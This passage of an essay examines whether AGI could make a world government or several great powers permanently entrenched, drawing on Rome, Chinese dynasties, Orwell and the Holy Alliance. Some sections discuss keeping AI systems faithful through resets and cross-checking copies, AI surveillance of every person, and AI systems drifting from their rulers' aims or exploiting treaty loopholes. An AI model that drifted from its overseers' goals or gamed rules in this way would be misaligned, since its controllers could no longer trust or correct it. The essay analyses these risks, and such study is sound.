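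The institution would then need AI systems that faithfully pursued the goals. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee this, but the problem would be easier for a dominant institution than it is for competing companies. It could settle for AI of roughly human ability. It could also ban rival systems, which would give it time to check its own with slow and expensive methods.

Even faithful systems might change as they learned about the world. To prevent this, the institution could reset them often and have fresh copies supervise the more experienced ones. For an important decision, it could start several copies of an original mind, brief each one differently and compare their verdicts. If three judges each had an independent 1% chance of having drifted, the chance that at least two had drifted would be about 0.03%. But copies of the same mind may share the same flaws. If there were a 0.1% chance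 that one argument would corrupt every copy, adding judges could not reduce the risk below 0.1%.

A very cautious institution could avoid dangerous arguments altogether by stopping research in philosophy, or even all technological progress. The absence of rivals would help it most here, because a state with competitors would fall behind them if it imposed such a ban, whereas a singleton could stagnate indefinitely without becoming easier to conquer.

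The last task would be to stop new rivals. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it might be enough to keep others from building weapons of mass destruction, forming an institution of similar strength or escaping into space. At the extreme, the institution could assign each person an AI system that watched them all the time. They estimate that computing power comparable to a human brain's, or greater, cost about $10 an hour to rent in 2022. At that price, watching eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly six times what the world produces. But the price of computing has fallen between sixfold and 300-fold per decade. At those rates it would take between eight and 26 years to fall a hundredfold, and the cost would then be about 6% of today's world output. It would be a negligible share of the output of an economy that AGI had made much richer.

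Natural disasters would probably not end such an institution. The standard estimate of the chance that a natural disaster will permanently destroy civilization this century is about one in 10,000. Most of that danger comes from events that darken the sky and kill crops, which nuclear-powered machines could survive.

They claim that all this would be feasible but say little about whether anyone would do it. They are confident that the institution could store information and suppress rivals, but less confident that it could keep AI systems faithful. They give at least a 20% chance that a society lasting trillions of years is possible. They say some things could still end the institution, including an encounter with a powerful alien civilization. Their main doubt about its control over people on Earth is cybersecurity, because one hack might do worldwide damage if everything depended on a single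 centre.

The argument is persuasive if we accept its premise that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to create the institution. But reaching that agreement is the hardest political step. Those powers would first have to agree on the institution's goals, knowing that they might never be able to change them.

### Rome and imperial China

Several empires have gone long periods without an equal rival, but none of their regimes lasted close to a thousand years in its original form. After Rome annexed Egypt in 30 BC, it had no serious competitor around the Mediterranean. To the east, the Parthians and later the Persians could defeat Roman armies but for centuries came nowhere near conquering the empire.

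Roman emperors often faced their greatest threat from their own soldiers. Between 235 and 284 Rome had more than twenty emperors, most of whom died violently. In the fifth century, Goths, Vandals and other outside peoples seized western provinces, and the empire lost the taxes that had paid its army. Yet rival Roman commanders had recruited many of their warriors for wars against each other. Odoacer, who deposed the last emperor in Italy in 476, was an officer in Roman service. The eastern half of the empire survived until 1453, apart from a break of several decades after crusaders took Constantinople in 1204.

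Rome also changed its values without a foreign rival forcing it to. The emperor Diocletian began a severe persecution of Christians in 303, but by 380 Christianity was the official religion. An institution that stored its founders' goals in the way *AGI and Lock-in* describes would try to prevent this kind of reversal.

China offers more cases, because one dynasty after another ruled all or most of the country.

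| Dynasty | End | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Qin | 206 BC | Rebellions |
| Han | 220 | Generals divided the empire after a peasant revolt, and one family took the throne |
| Sui | 618 | Rebellions and a palace coup after failed invasions of a Korean kingdom |
| Tang | 907 | A military governor took the throne |
| Song | 1279 | Mongol conquest |
| Yuan | 1368 | Chinese rebels drove out the Mongol rulers |
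| Ming | 1644 | Rebels took Beijing, and Manchu armies then conquered the country |
| Qing | 1912 | Mutiny and revolution |

Outsiders conquered the Song and completed the fall of the Ming, while people inside the empire ended the other six dynasties in the table. The Song had powerful northern neighbours throughout, so it is a poor example of a regime without rivals. The table leaves out the Jin, who reunited China in 280 but lost the north within four decades, largely to peoples already living inside its borders.

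Outside peoples did more damage than this count suggests, because defending against them helped cause rebellions. The Tang court gave large armies to its frontier generals. One of them, An Lushan, rebelled in 755 and captured both capitals, and the dynasty never fully recovered its authority. The Ming raised taxes to fight the Manchus, which added to the hardship that drove people to join the rebels. A world government would have no frontier and no need for such armies, so it would avoid some of the internal dangers that ruined these dynasties.

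A new Chinese dynasty seldom changed the system of government. The Han kept much of what the Qin had built, and emperors went on ruling through appointed officials for more than two thousand years. A ruling family could lose power while most people noticed little change in how the state treated them.

AI could remove many of the causes of these collapses. Obedient machines would not proclaim a general as emperor, murder an unpopular emperor, or hide taxes from the court. In the later Han, children repeatedly inherited the throne, and their relatives and palace eunuchs fought over who would govern for them. An ageless ruler, or an AI system that carried out a dead ruler's wishes, would end such struggles. Peasant revolts would be hopeless against a state that could detect them forming and did not depend on peasants for food or taxes.

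Quarrels among the rulers would be harder to prevent. Diocletian divided the Roman empire among four emperors, and civil war broke out within about a year of his retirement in 305. If several people shared command of the machines, a dispute over who could give orders might divide the machines too. The founders could try to avoid this by building in a procedure for settling disputes, but they would first have to trust one another enough to agree on it.

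These empires are good evidence that a regime without equal rivals can still fall from within, as Kant expected. They are much weaker evidence about a world regime with AGI, because so many of them fell to people whose work AGI could do. The danger is a regime that has no foreign rivals and also doesn't need human supporters, and world government alone would bring about only the first of these conditions.

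### What a world authority could prevent

Bostrom wants a good singleton mainly because it could solve problems that separate powers may be unable to solve. Arms races are expensive even when they don't lead to war, and no country wants to stop first. A race to settle space could use up resources that everyone might have shared. One state might also gain a decisive lead and use it to harm the rest of humanity. A singleton set up in advance could share the benefits more fairly.

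Nuclear war has long been a central concern for advocates of world government. Deterrence has worked so far, but it has to keep working for as long as states have nuclear weapons. By Somin's arithmetic, a 1% yearly chance of nuclear war would also add up to 63% over a century. Anyone who rejects world government because of its cumulative risks also has to count the cumulative risks of not having one.

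The political scientist Alexander Wendt argued in 2003 that a world state is inevitable. According to *The Resurgent Idea of World Government*, he expects weaker societies to realise that they cannot be truly independent while a great power is free to attack them. Looser international bodies would not reassure them, because nothing would stop a great power that ignored the rules. Wendt thinks a world state could leave local cultures and politics alone as long as it prevented war.

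His account of what weaker societies want is more convincing than his prediction, because some have found other ways to protect themselves. North Korea built nuclear weapons, and many smaller countries rely on an ally for protection.

In *Bounding Power*, Daniel Deudney argues that states could unite to avoid nuclear war but might fail to do so in time. He proposes a small, decentralised world republic that would restrain and divide power, much as the founders of the United States tried to do. Kant warned that a world government would become despotic. Deudney replies that governments justify heavy taxes, conscription and martial law by pointing to foreign enemies, which a world government would not have.

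Some regimes have become more repressive under foreign threat, which gives Deudney's argument some support. But rulers can also use enemies at home to justify repression, and a regime with obedient machines might not need a justification. His argument gives a reason to expect a free world republic to stay free, but it offers little hope to people if a dictator has already taken over.

If a world government's provinces keep enough weapons to resist the centre, they can stop a tyrant, but they can also go to war with one another. If the centre can defeat them all, the only remaining safeguard is to divide power within it, for example among courts, an elected assembly and whoever commands the machines. Somin doubts that constitutional limits would hold, since the central governments of the United States, Canada and Australia have all expanded, often during crises.

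AI might make such limits last longer. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that people could make an institution resistant to all changes except those they had endorsed, such as the results of a vote. AI systems that refused to help anyone cancel an election would protect voters as effectively as other systems might protect a dictator. But if the founders made a mistake in the voting rules, the same systems would preserve it.

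Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could keep varied societies within it. Somin gives a reason to doubt this, arguing that a world government has to override some local differences or there would be no point in having one. Both could be right about a government that stopped provinces from building weapons but let them differ in almost everything else. Such a government would be better than a world of entrenched dictatorships, and perhaps even better than a world of free but heavily armed states.

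The process of creating a world government could be terrible, though. The philosopher Bertrand Russell once argued that the nuclear age had made a world government immediately necessary and that only a war against the Soviet Union could create one. Bostrom warns that trying to impose a singleton by force while other powers can still resist could be harmful and dangerous.

### The AI agreements of 2026

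The AI agreements that governments discussed in 2026 are a long way from a singleton or a world government. In September, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two countries would hold talks by November. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI, and the dialogue covers AI in general. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, though the Chinese statement refers to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

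On 10 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, but that their interests "will not always coincide", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen later that month, Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this. Trump has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

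These arrangements do not resemble a singleton, because they create no authority above the two governments. The published statements mention no inspections or penalties, and either side could stop answering the other's messages. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 and remained rivals for almost three more decades. The Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946, would have gone much further by putting dangerous atomic work under an international authority and denying every country a veto over the punishment of violators. The plan failed, and the United States and the Soviet Union went on building bombs.

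In November Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called on her colleagues to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence, but an American law could not bind China. A worldwide ban would need a binding agreement, inspectors who could find hidden data centres and somebody with the power to shut them down. It would control only one technology, not taxation or territory, so it would not meet Bostrom's definition of a singleton.

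It could come closer to meeting that definition if the enforcers kept advanced AI for themselves. An inspectorate that alone had such systems might eventually be able to defeat any threat to its position, whatever its founding treaty allowed. Somin thinks a world government that did not call itself one could be especially dangerous, because voters would be slower to notice it. 80,000 Hours accepts that strong international enforcement may be necessary and that a totalitarian group could capture it, and says it is unsure how to weigh the two dangers. One precaution would be to deny the inspectors any AI they forbid to others. Another would be to require several independent governments to approve each use of force, though any of them could then block action against its own violations.

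## Several entrenched great powers side by side

If governments never create an authority above themselves, a few great powers may keep dividing the world among them. The foreign rivals that Caplan valued would still exist, but they would help people under a bad regime only if they could defeat it, outdo it or offer a better example. Rivals that were just as entrenched might do none of these. 80,000 Hours treats external competition as an obstacle that a lasting totalitarian regime would have to remove, but George Orwell, in *You and the Atom Bomb* (1945), thought that several such regimes could survive side by side.

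### Orwell's stalemate

Orwell began by arguing that ordinary people can fight their rulers when the dominant weapon is cheap and simple, like the musket, but that expensive weapons like the bombing plane give states more power over individuals and industrial countries more power over poor ones. The atomic bomb seemed so expensive that only three or four countries could make it.

Orwell then supposed that these countries would tacitly agree never to use the bomb on one another. They would be "unable to conquer one another", and each would be closed to the outside world and ruled by an oligarchy that its people could not overthrow. He could see nothing that would upset this balance except slow changes in population.

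Snowdon, in *An introduction to Nineteen Eighty-Four* (2024), traces the idea partly to the Tehran conference of 1943, where the American, Soviet and British leaders discussed the post-war settlement. Another source was the American writer James Burnham, who in 1941 predicted three super-states run by managers. Burnham also predicted that Germany and Japan would win the war, and Orwell pointed out how often he had been wrong.

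In a 1944 letter that Snowdon quotes, Orwell added that Hitler could not decree that two and two made five, because his gunners needed correct arithmetic. He thought a ruler whom nobody could conquer might be able to.

Orwell developed this claim in *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949). A forbidden book inside the novel explains that war used to keep ruling classes sane, because rivals sooner or later conquered inefficient nations. Three super-states now fight continuously over the regions between them, but none can be conquered. Their rulers have to match one another's weapons, but otherwise they can deny almost any fact. Their societies are nearly identical, so none would gain by winning, and by staying at war the three regimes "prop one another up, like three sheaves of corn".

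The argument has four premises:

1. No power can conquer another or force it to give way.
2. No power depends on the others for anything its rulers need.
3. No population can remove its own rulers.
4. No power is so much freer or richer than the rest that its example unsettles them.

Nuclear weapons do much to secure the first premise. No great power fully meets the second today. AGI might secure the third. The fourth depends on which regimes survive.

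### The Cold War as a test

*Orwell and fictional evidence for dictatorship stability* points out that a novel is not evidence about the world. Orwell's forecasting record was also mixed, since he had expected the Second World War to destroy British democracy in its pre-war form. But his 1945 essay made predictions that we can check against the next 45 years.

He was right that the nuclear powers would avoid using the bomb on one another. In a 2021 commentary on Econlib, Caplan calls this restraint probably the least plausible feature of the novel, where it follows a nuclear war. He argues that leaders reckless enough to start such a war would be very unlikely to stop just short of ruin. The first to propose a ceasefire would look like a traitor, and his colleagues would expect the enemy to exploit the offer. The objection has much less force against the essay, in which the restraint comes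 before any nuclear war, as it did in reality.

Orwell was wrong to fear that the prospects of people without the bomb would become even more hopeless. Dozens of colonies gained independence within thirty years. Guerrillas armed largely with cheap weapons outlasted the United States in Vietnam and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. The balance between the blocs also kept shifting. In another Econlib post, Caplan counts about 25 countries that joined the Soviet bloc between 1945 and 1989, before the bloc broke apart.

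The biggest difference from Orwell's world was that only one of the two blocs was totalitarian, as Cyprus Mail's *On the road to 1984?* observes. The United States supported many dictators, but it and its richest allies were democracies, and Soviet leaders could see how much better people lived there. The fourth premise was therefore false from the start, and by 1991 the third had proved false too.

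China and the Soviet Union were closer to Orwell's picture of similar regimes in a stalemate. They quarrelled openly from about 1960 and fought on their border in 1969, when both had nuclear weapons. Neither tried to conquer the other, and both communist parties stayed in power for at least another two decades. But they did not prop each other up for long. China improved its relations with the United States instead, an option it would not have if every great power were entrenched.

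Caplan also disputes two of the novel's explanations for why its super-states are stable. In the novel, their rulers avoid conquests because they could not absorb foreign cultures. Caplan replies that they already govern extremely varied populations, since one super-state stretches from Portugal to Siberia. If he is right, only military strength holds the frontiers in place, and a new weapon could move them. He also rejects the novel's claim that war keeps people obedient by keeping them poor, and thinks they obey because they fear a foreign enemy. Mises Daily similarly calls perpetual cold war the key to totalitarian rule in the novel. Relying on fear makes the stalemate easier to sustain, because rulers can frighten people without wasting most of what the economy produces.

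The claim about truth holds up fairly well in a weaker form: rivalry made communist regimes face facts in the fields their rulers cared about, and much less elsewhere. Caplan notes in Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary Part 6* that these regimes gave people poor incentives to make consumer goods but good ones in the army, the secret police and the space programme.

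Orwell did not always believe in the stalemate. In a 1946 essay on Burnham, he predicted that the Soviet regime would either democratise or perish, because he thought slavery was no longer a stable basis for society. This forecast proved more accurate than the stalemate he is famous for predicting. But it assumed that rulers need people to work for them, and AGI could end that need.

### Five ways the stalemate could end

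A false alarm or a disputed border might start a war, which could end a stalemate even between identical powers. Orwell, in *Toward European Unity* (1947), feared that several countries would acquire atomic bombs and destroy the world's industrial centres. He expected even the technical victor to be too damaged to rebuild, leaving the survivors to live by subsistence farming. A power with machines that could rebuild its industry might recover and would then have no rivals left.

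One power could also pull ahead of the rest through better technology, more resources or faster growth, even if all of them treated their people alike. If growth accelerated, a small initial lead could be enough. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay published by Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, would probably make one country or alliance far more powerful than all the others. In that case, a world of evenly matched powers would soon give way to domination by one of them.

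A regime could collapse from within, whether or not it differed from its neighbours. If machines had made revolt hopeless, the most likely causes would be a quarrel among the rulers, a software failure or AI systems that stopped pursuing the rulers' aims. Collapse might not free anyone, because neighbouring powers could divide the territory or install a client government.

The powers could merge by treaty. Similar regimes would probably find this easier, since fewer of their goals would conflict, but each set of rulers would have to trust the others with its survival. A full merger would create a singleton, and the people under it would lose any benefit they had got from the rivalry.

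A freer power could also weaken the others by its example. Of the five endings, only this one requires one power to treat its people better than the rest do. Where people could not act on the example, it would have to persuade their rulers, as the West helped to persuade Gorbachev. Orwell hoped for this ending, and wanted Western Europe to unite as a democratic socialist federation and show the world that people could live in freedom and security. According to *George Orwell on political realism and the future of Europe*, he saw the union as a means of survival in a world struggle rather than a step towards peace.

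### Three regimes compared with one

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an entrenched regime has a 1% chance of ending each year. A single world regime would then have a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 36.6%, chance of lasting a century. If there were three such regimes with independent risks, the chance that all three would last the century would be 0.366³, or 4.9%, and the chance that at least one would is 1 − (1 − 0.366)³, or 74.5%.

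For any one person, the chance that the regime now ruling them will outlast the century is therefore 36.6% in both worlds. Under a world regime, the outcome is the same for everyone. With three regimes, there is a 95% chance that at least one will end, which might create a refuge or an example for people elsewhere, but entrenched rule is also twice as likely to survive somewhere.

A world regime would have no foreign enemies, so it might face a lower yearly risk than each of the three regimes. If that risk were 0.3%, it would have a 74% chance of lasting the century, about the same as the chance that at least one of the three does.

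The three risks would probably not be independent. If the regimes bought or copied the same AI systems, a single flaw could disable all of them at once. A new method of control would also spread quickly from one regime to the others. In the second row of the table below, half of each regime's yearly risk comes from causes that would end all three together.

The regimes might also rescue one another, since even an enemy can have reason to fear a great power's collapse. In August 1991 President George H. W. Bush warned Ukrainians against "suicidal nationalism", while his government worried about who would control the nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union broke up. In the table's third row, foreign help halves each regime's risk as long as another regime is left to provide it.

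One regime's fall can also make others more likely to fall, as happened in 1848 and 1989. The fourth row covers the case where one regime's end raises the yearly risk for each of the others to 5%.

| Assumption | All three last a century | At least one lasts | A given regime lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent risks | 4.9% | 74.5% | 36.6% |
| Half the risk shared | 13% | 57% | 37% |
| Mutual rescue | 22% | 89% | 59% |
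| Contagion | 4.9% | 15% | 9% |

Shared risks barely change any one regime's chance of survival, but they make the three more likely to survive or collapse together, as a world regime would. The regimes' subjects fare much worse if the regimes rescue one another. They fare best if one regime's collapse can spread to the others, which would make three regimes less durable than a single one with the same starting risk.

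AI would probably make revolutions less likely to spread between countries. In 1989 crowds and soldiers in one country learned from events in another that their rulers could fall, but that knowledge is of little use to people who cannot revolt. Malware might still spread from one automated state to the next. Regimes could also rescue each other more easily, since one could send another working copies of its police software in a few hours. The decision to help would be political, and the best evidence on how regimes would make it comes from nineteenth-century Europe.

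### The Holy Alliance

In September 1815, after Napoleon's final defeat, the rulers of Russia, Austria and Prussia signed the Holy Alliance, a vague promise to help one another as Christian monarchs. At Troppau in 1820, they claimed a right to reverse revolutions in other states, by force if necessary. Austrian troops restored absolute monarchy in Naples the next year. Britain objected to the claim and stayed out of the alliance.

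The largest rescue took place in Hungary, which belonged to the Austrian emperor, Franz Joseph. Revolution had spread there in 1848, and in April 1849 the Hungarian parliament declared the ruling Habsburg family deposed. Franz Joseph had lost control of most of the country and appealed to Tsar Nicholas I, who sent roughly 200,000 soldiers. The main Hungarian army surrendered to the Russians in August.

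Nicholas asked for no territory in return, but he was also protecting himself. Polish exiles were commanding Hungarian troops, and he feared a Hungarian victory would encourage an uprising in Russian Poland. Austria might eventually have won without him, since its army was recovering by that summer, but his help made the victory faster and much more certain.

Austria turned against Russia within five years. In 1853 Russian troops occupied Moldavia and Wallachia, two Ottoman principalities on the lower Danube, where Austria had important trade and did not want a powerful neighbour. Austria demanded that the Russians leave, and then moved its own soldiers in. In December 1855 it threatened to join Britain and France in the Crimean War, which helped persuade Russia to accept unfavourable peace terms.

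Russia no longer protected Austria after that. It stood aside in 1859, when France and Sardinia defeated Austria and took Lombardy, and again in 1866, when Prussia, the third founder of the Holy Alliance, defeated Austria in seven weeks. In 1867 the weakened Franz Joseph granted Hungary its own parliament and government, a settlement that the Russian rescue had delayed by eighteen years.

The three monarchies drew together again in the 1870s but fell out over the Balkans. In 1914 Russia went to war with the other two. Revolutions ended all three monarchies within about twenty months, the last in November 1918.

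Rival autocrats seem to protect one another when they fear the same revolution, but in this case a serious quarrel over territory ended the protection. Great powers that could not conquer one another would have fewer such quarrels, so their alliances might last longer, but they would also have less reason to form alliances. Nicholas worried about Hungary because Poles might imitate the Hungarians. A ruler whose own subjects could not revolt would not need to care whether his neighbour's did, unless he worried about the security of the neighbour's nuclear weapons or expected a third power to take over the neighbour's country.

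The Holy Alliance also had freer neighbours. Lajos Kossuth, who had led the Hungarian revolution, fled to the Ottoman Empire in 1849. Austria and Russia wanted the leading refugees handed over, but the sultan, backed by the British and French navies, refused. Kossuth later spoke to huge crowds in Britain and the United States. If every great power had belonged to the Holy Alliance, Austria would probably have executed him, as it did thirteen Hungarian commanders in October 1849.

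### Bargains that AI systems enforce

Nicholas had no way to make Austria return the favor. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which both sides would gain from a bargain but neither can be sure the other will keep it.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two powers share a world worth 100, and a war would destroy 20 of it and leave the rest to the winner. They are equally strong today, so each can expect 40 from a war. In ten years the first power will have an 80% chance of winning, so the second could expect only 16 from a war then. Both would prefer a permanent equal split, worth 50 each, to a war now. But the second power knows its rival will be able to demand much more in ten years, so it may attack now.

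*AGI and Lock-in* proposes that powers with different values could solve this problem by jointly designing AI systems that embody a compromise and giving those systems enough military power to enforce it. In the example, the second power could accept the equal split because its rival could not break the agreement later.

MacAskill thinks such treaties could bind countries indefinitely. Every military and law-enforcement AI system and robot in both countries would have to follow the treaty, and each side would have to be able to check this. He expects future methods for reading an AI system's internal workings could make such checks possible, at least in principle. Both countries might want the treaty to avoid the losses from war and economic conflict.

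*Treaty-Following AI* describes a more modest version, without a joint enforcer. Each state's AI agents would obey its instructions unless doing so would break a designated treaty. Conversely, *Law-Following AI 3* argues that AI agents willing to break the law would make promises between the leading AI nations less credible.

Verification is the main difficulty. An inspector who could examine a rival's military AI well enough to confirm that it would obey the treaty might also learn how to defeat it. *Treaty-Following AI* calls this a trade-off between security and transparency, and predicts that the proposed agents would ease it by making some other monitoring unnecessary. But someone would still have to confirm that a state had no other agents. If the treaty covered a million robots and one side had hidden a factory that could build a million more, even an honest inspection of the first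 million would provide little assurance. The agents might also exploit loopholes in the treaty's text.

Existing proposals for AI treaties rely on states to enforce them. A draft by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described in its *Summary* (2026), would ban developing artificial superintelligence. It allows sanctions against violators and, if other methods fail, narrow cyber or military operations against their facilities. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a speaker presenting MIRI research acknowledges how hard it would be to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work. An enforcer made of AI systems would face the same problem and might be harder to overrule when it made a mistake.

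A power that expects to win an arms race has little reason to sign an agreement with its rivals. The best time to reach one is while nobody knows who will lead, but the methods needed to verify it may not exist by then. Building a joint enforcer would also be dangerous, because it would have to be stronger than any of the parties, and anyone who secretly influenced its training could end up controlling all of them.

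Even a treaty that worked perfectly might be bad for the people living under it, because their rulers would write it. *Treaty-Following AI* mentions, as a possible treaty term, a ban on AI agents supporting coups against governments, whether democratically elected "or simply incumbent". Such a ban would protect dictators from foreign-backed rebels as well as democracies from subversion. Entrenched rulers could go further and agree to return each other's refugees, block each other's broadcasts and help suppress any revolt. This would be the programme agreed at Troppau, but with an enforcer that could have held Austria to it in 1854. Free governments with enough bargaining power could instead insist on a right to emigrate, which might be one of the few ways to help people inside an entrenched state without a war.

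### When the first division of power could last

Powers might not need a treaty if defence became much easier than attack. In Forethought's essay, MacAskill argues that a lasting advantage for defenders could preserve a balance of power indefinitely and end regime change through conquest. A single country could use AGI to make its institutions permanent without ruling the world, as long as it kept a stable share of world power.

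He acknowledges that such advantages have always been temporary. Castles and trenches protected defenders until attackers found ways to overcome them. The balance would last only if defence remained easier than attack until inventors had discovered essentially every useful technology, after which no new weapon could upset the balance.

MacAskill thinks this could most plausibly happen in space, because whoever settled a star system first might be able to hold it against anyone who came later. An invading fleet would have to slow down in full view of the defenders, who could draw on the industry of the whole system. Settlement could also begin surprisingly early. He estimates that the energy the Sun puts out in minutes or hours would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy, and to other galaxies, at close to the speed of light.

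The rules for the first division would then matter enormously. If settlers could keep whatever they reached, the strongest powers of the day would own nearly everything. An auction would favour the richest. *AGI and Lock-in* adds that if many independent groups set out in different directions, worldwide coordination could become permanently impossible, which would rule out a later merger by treaty.

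Nobody knows whether defence would have this advantage. Even if a star system could be held against conquest, it might not be safe from destruction, because an attacker who only wanted to destroy it would not need to slow down. If occupied territory turned out to be vulnerable, *AGI and Lock-in* considers the result hard to predict. On Earth, distance would give the powers no comparable protection, because they would be within minutes of one another's missiles and connected to the same networks.

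The prospect of a permanent division could cause a war. Each power would want to claim as much as possible before the others did, and one that was falling behind might prefer to fight before the division became permanent. *How to make the future better* shares Davidson's concern that one country could outgrow the rest by claiming the solar system's resources. It favours rules for governing space but acknowledges that many of the measures it proposes could further an arms race.

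A reader commenting on *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, Forethought's summary of MacAskill's essay, asks whether several undying institutions with conflicting values would keep evolving by natural selection. They might, as long as some could grow by taking from the others. If defence were strong enough to stop that, selection would mostly end once the powers had claimed all available resources.

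Strong defences would protect free societies and tyrannies alike from invasion. A free society could still become a tyranny through a coup or a bad law, and its neighbours would then be unable to intervene. If tyrannies with obedient machines never became free again, even a small yearly risk of this happening would gradually leave a world of several free powers with none.
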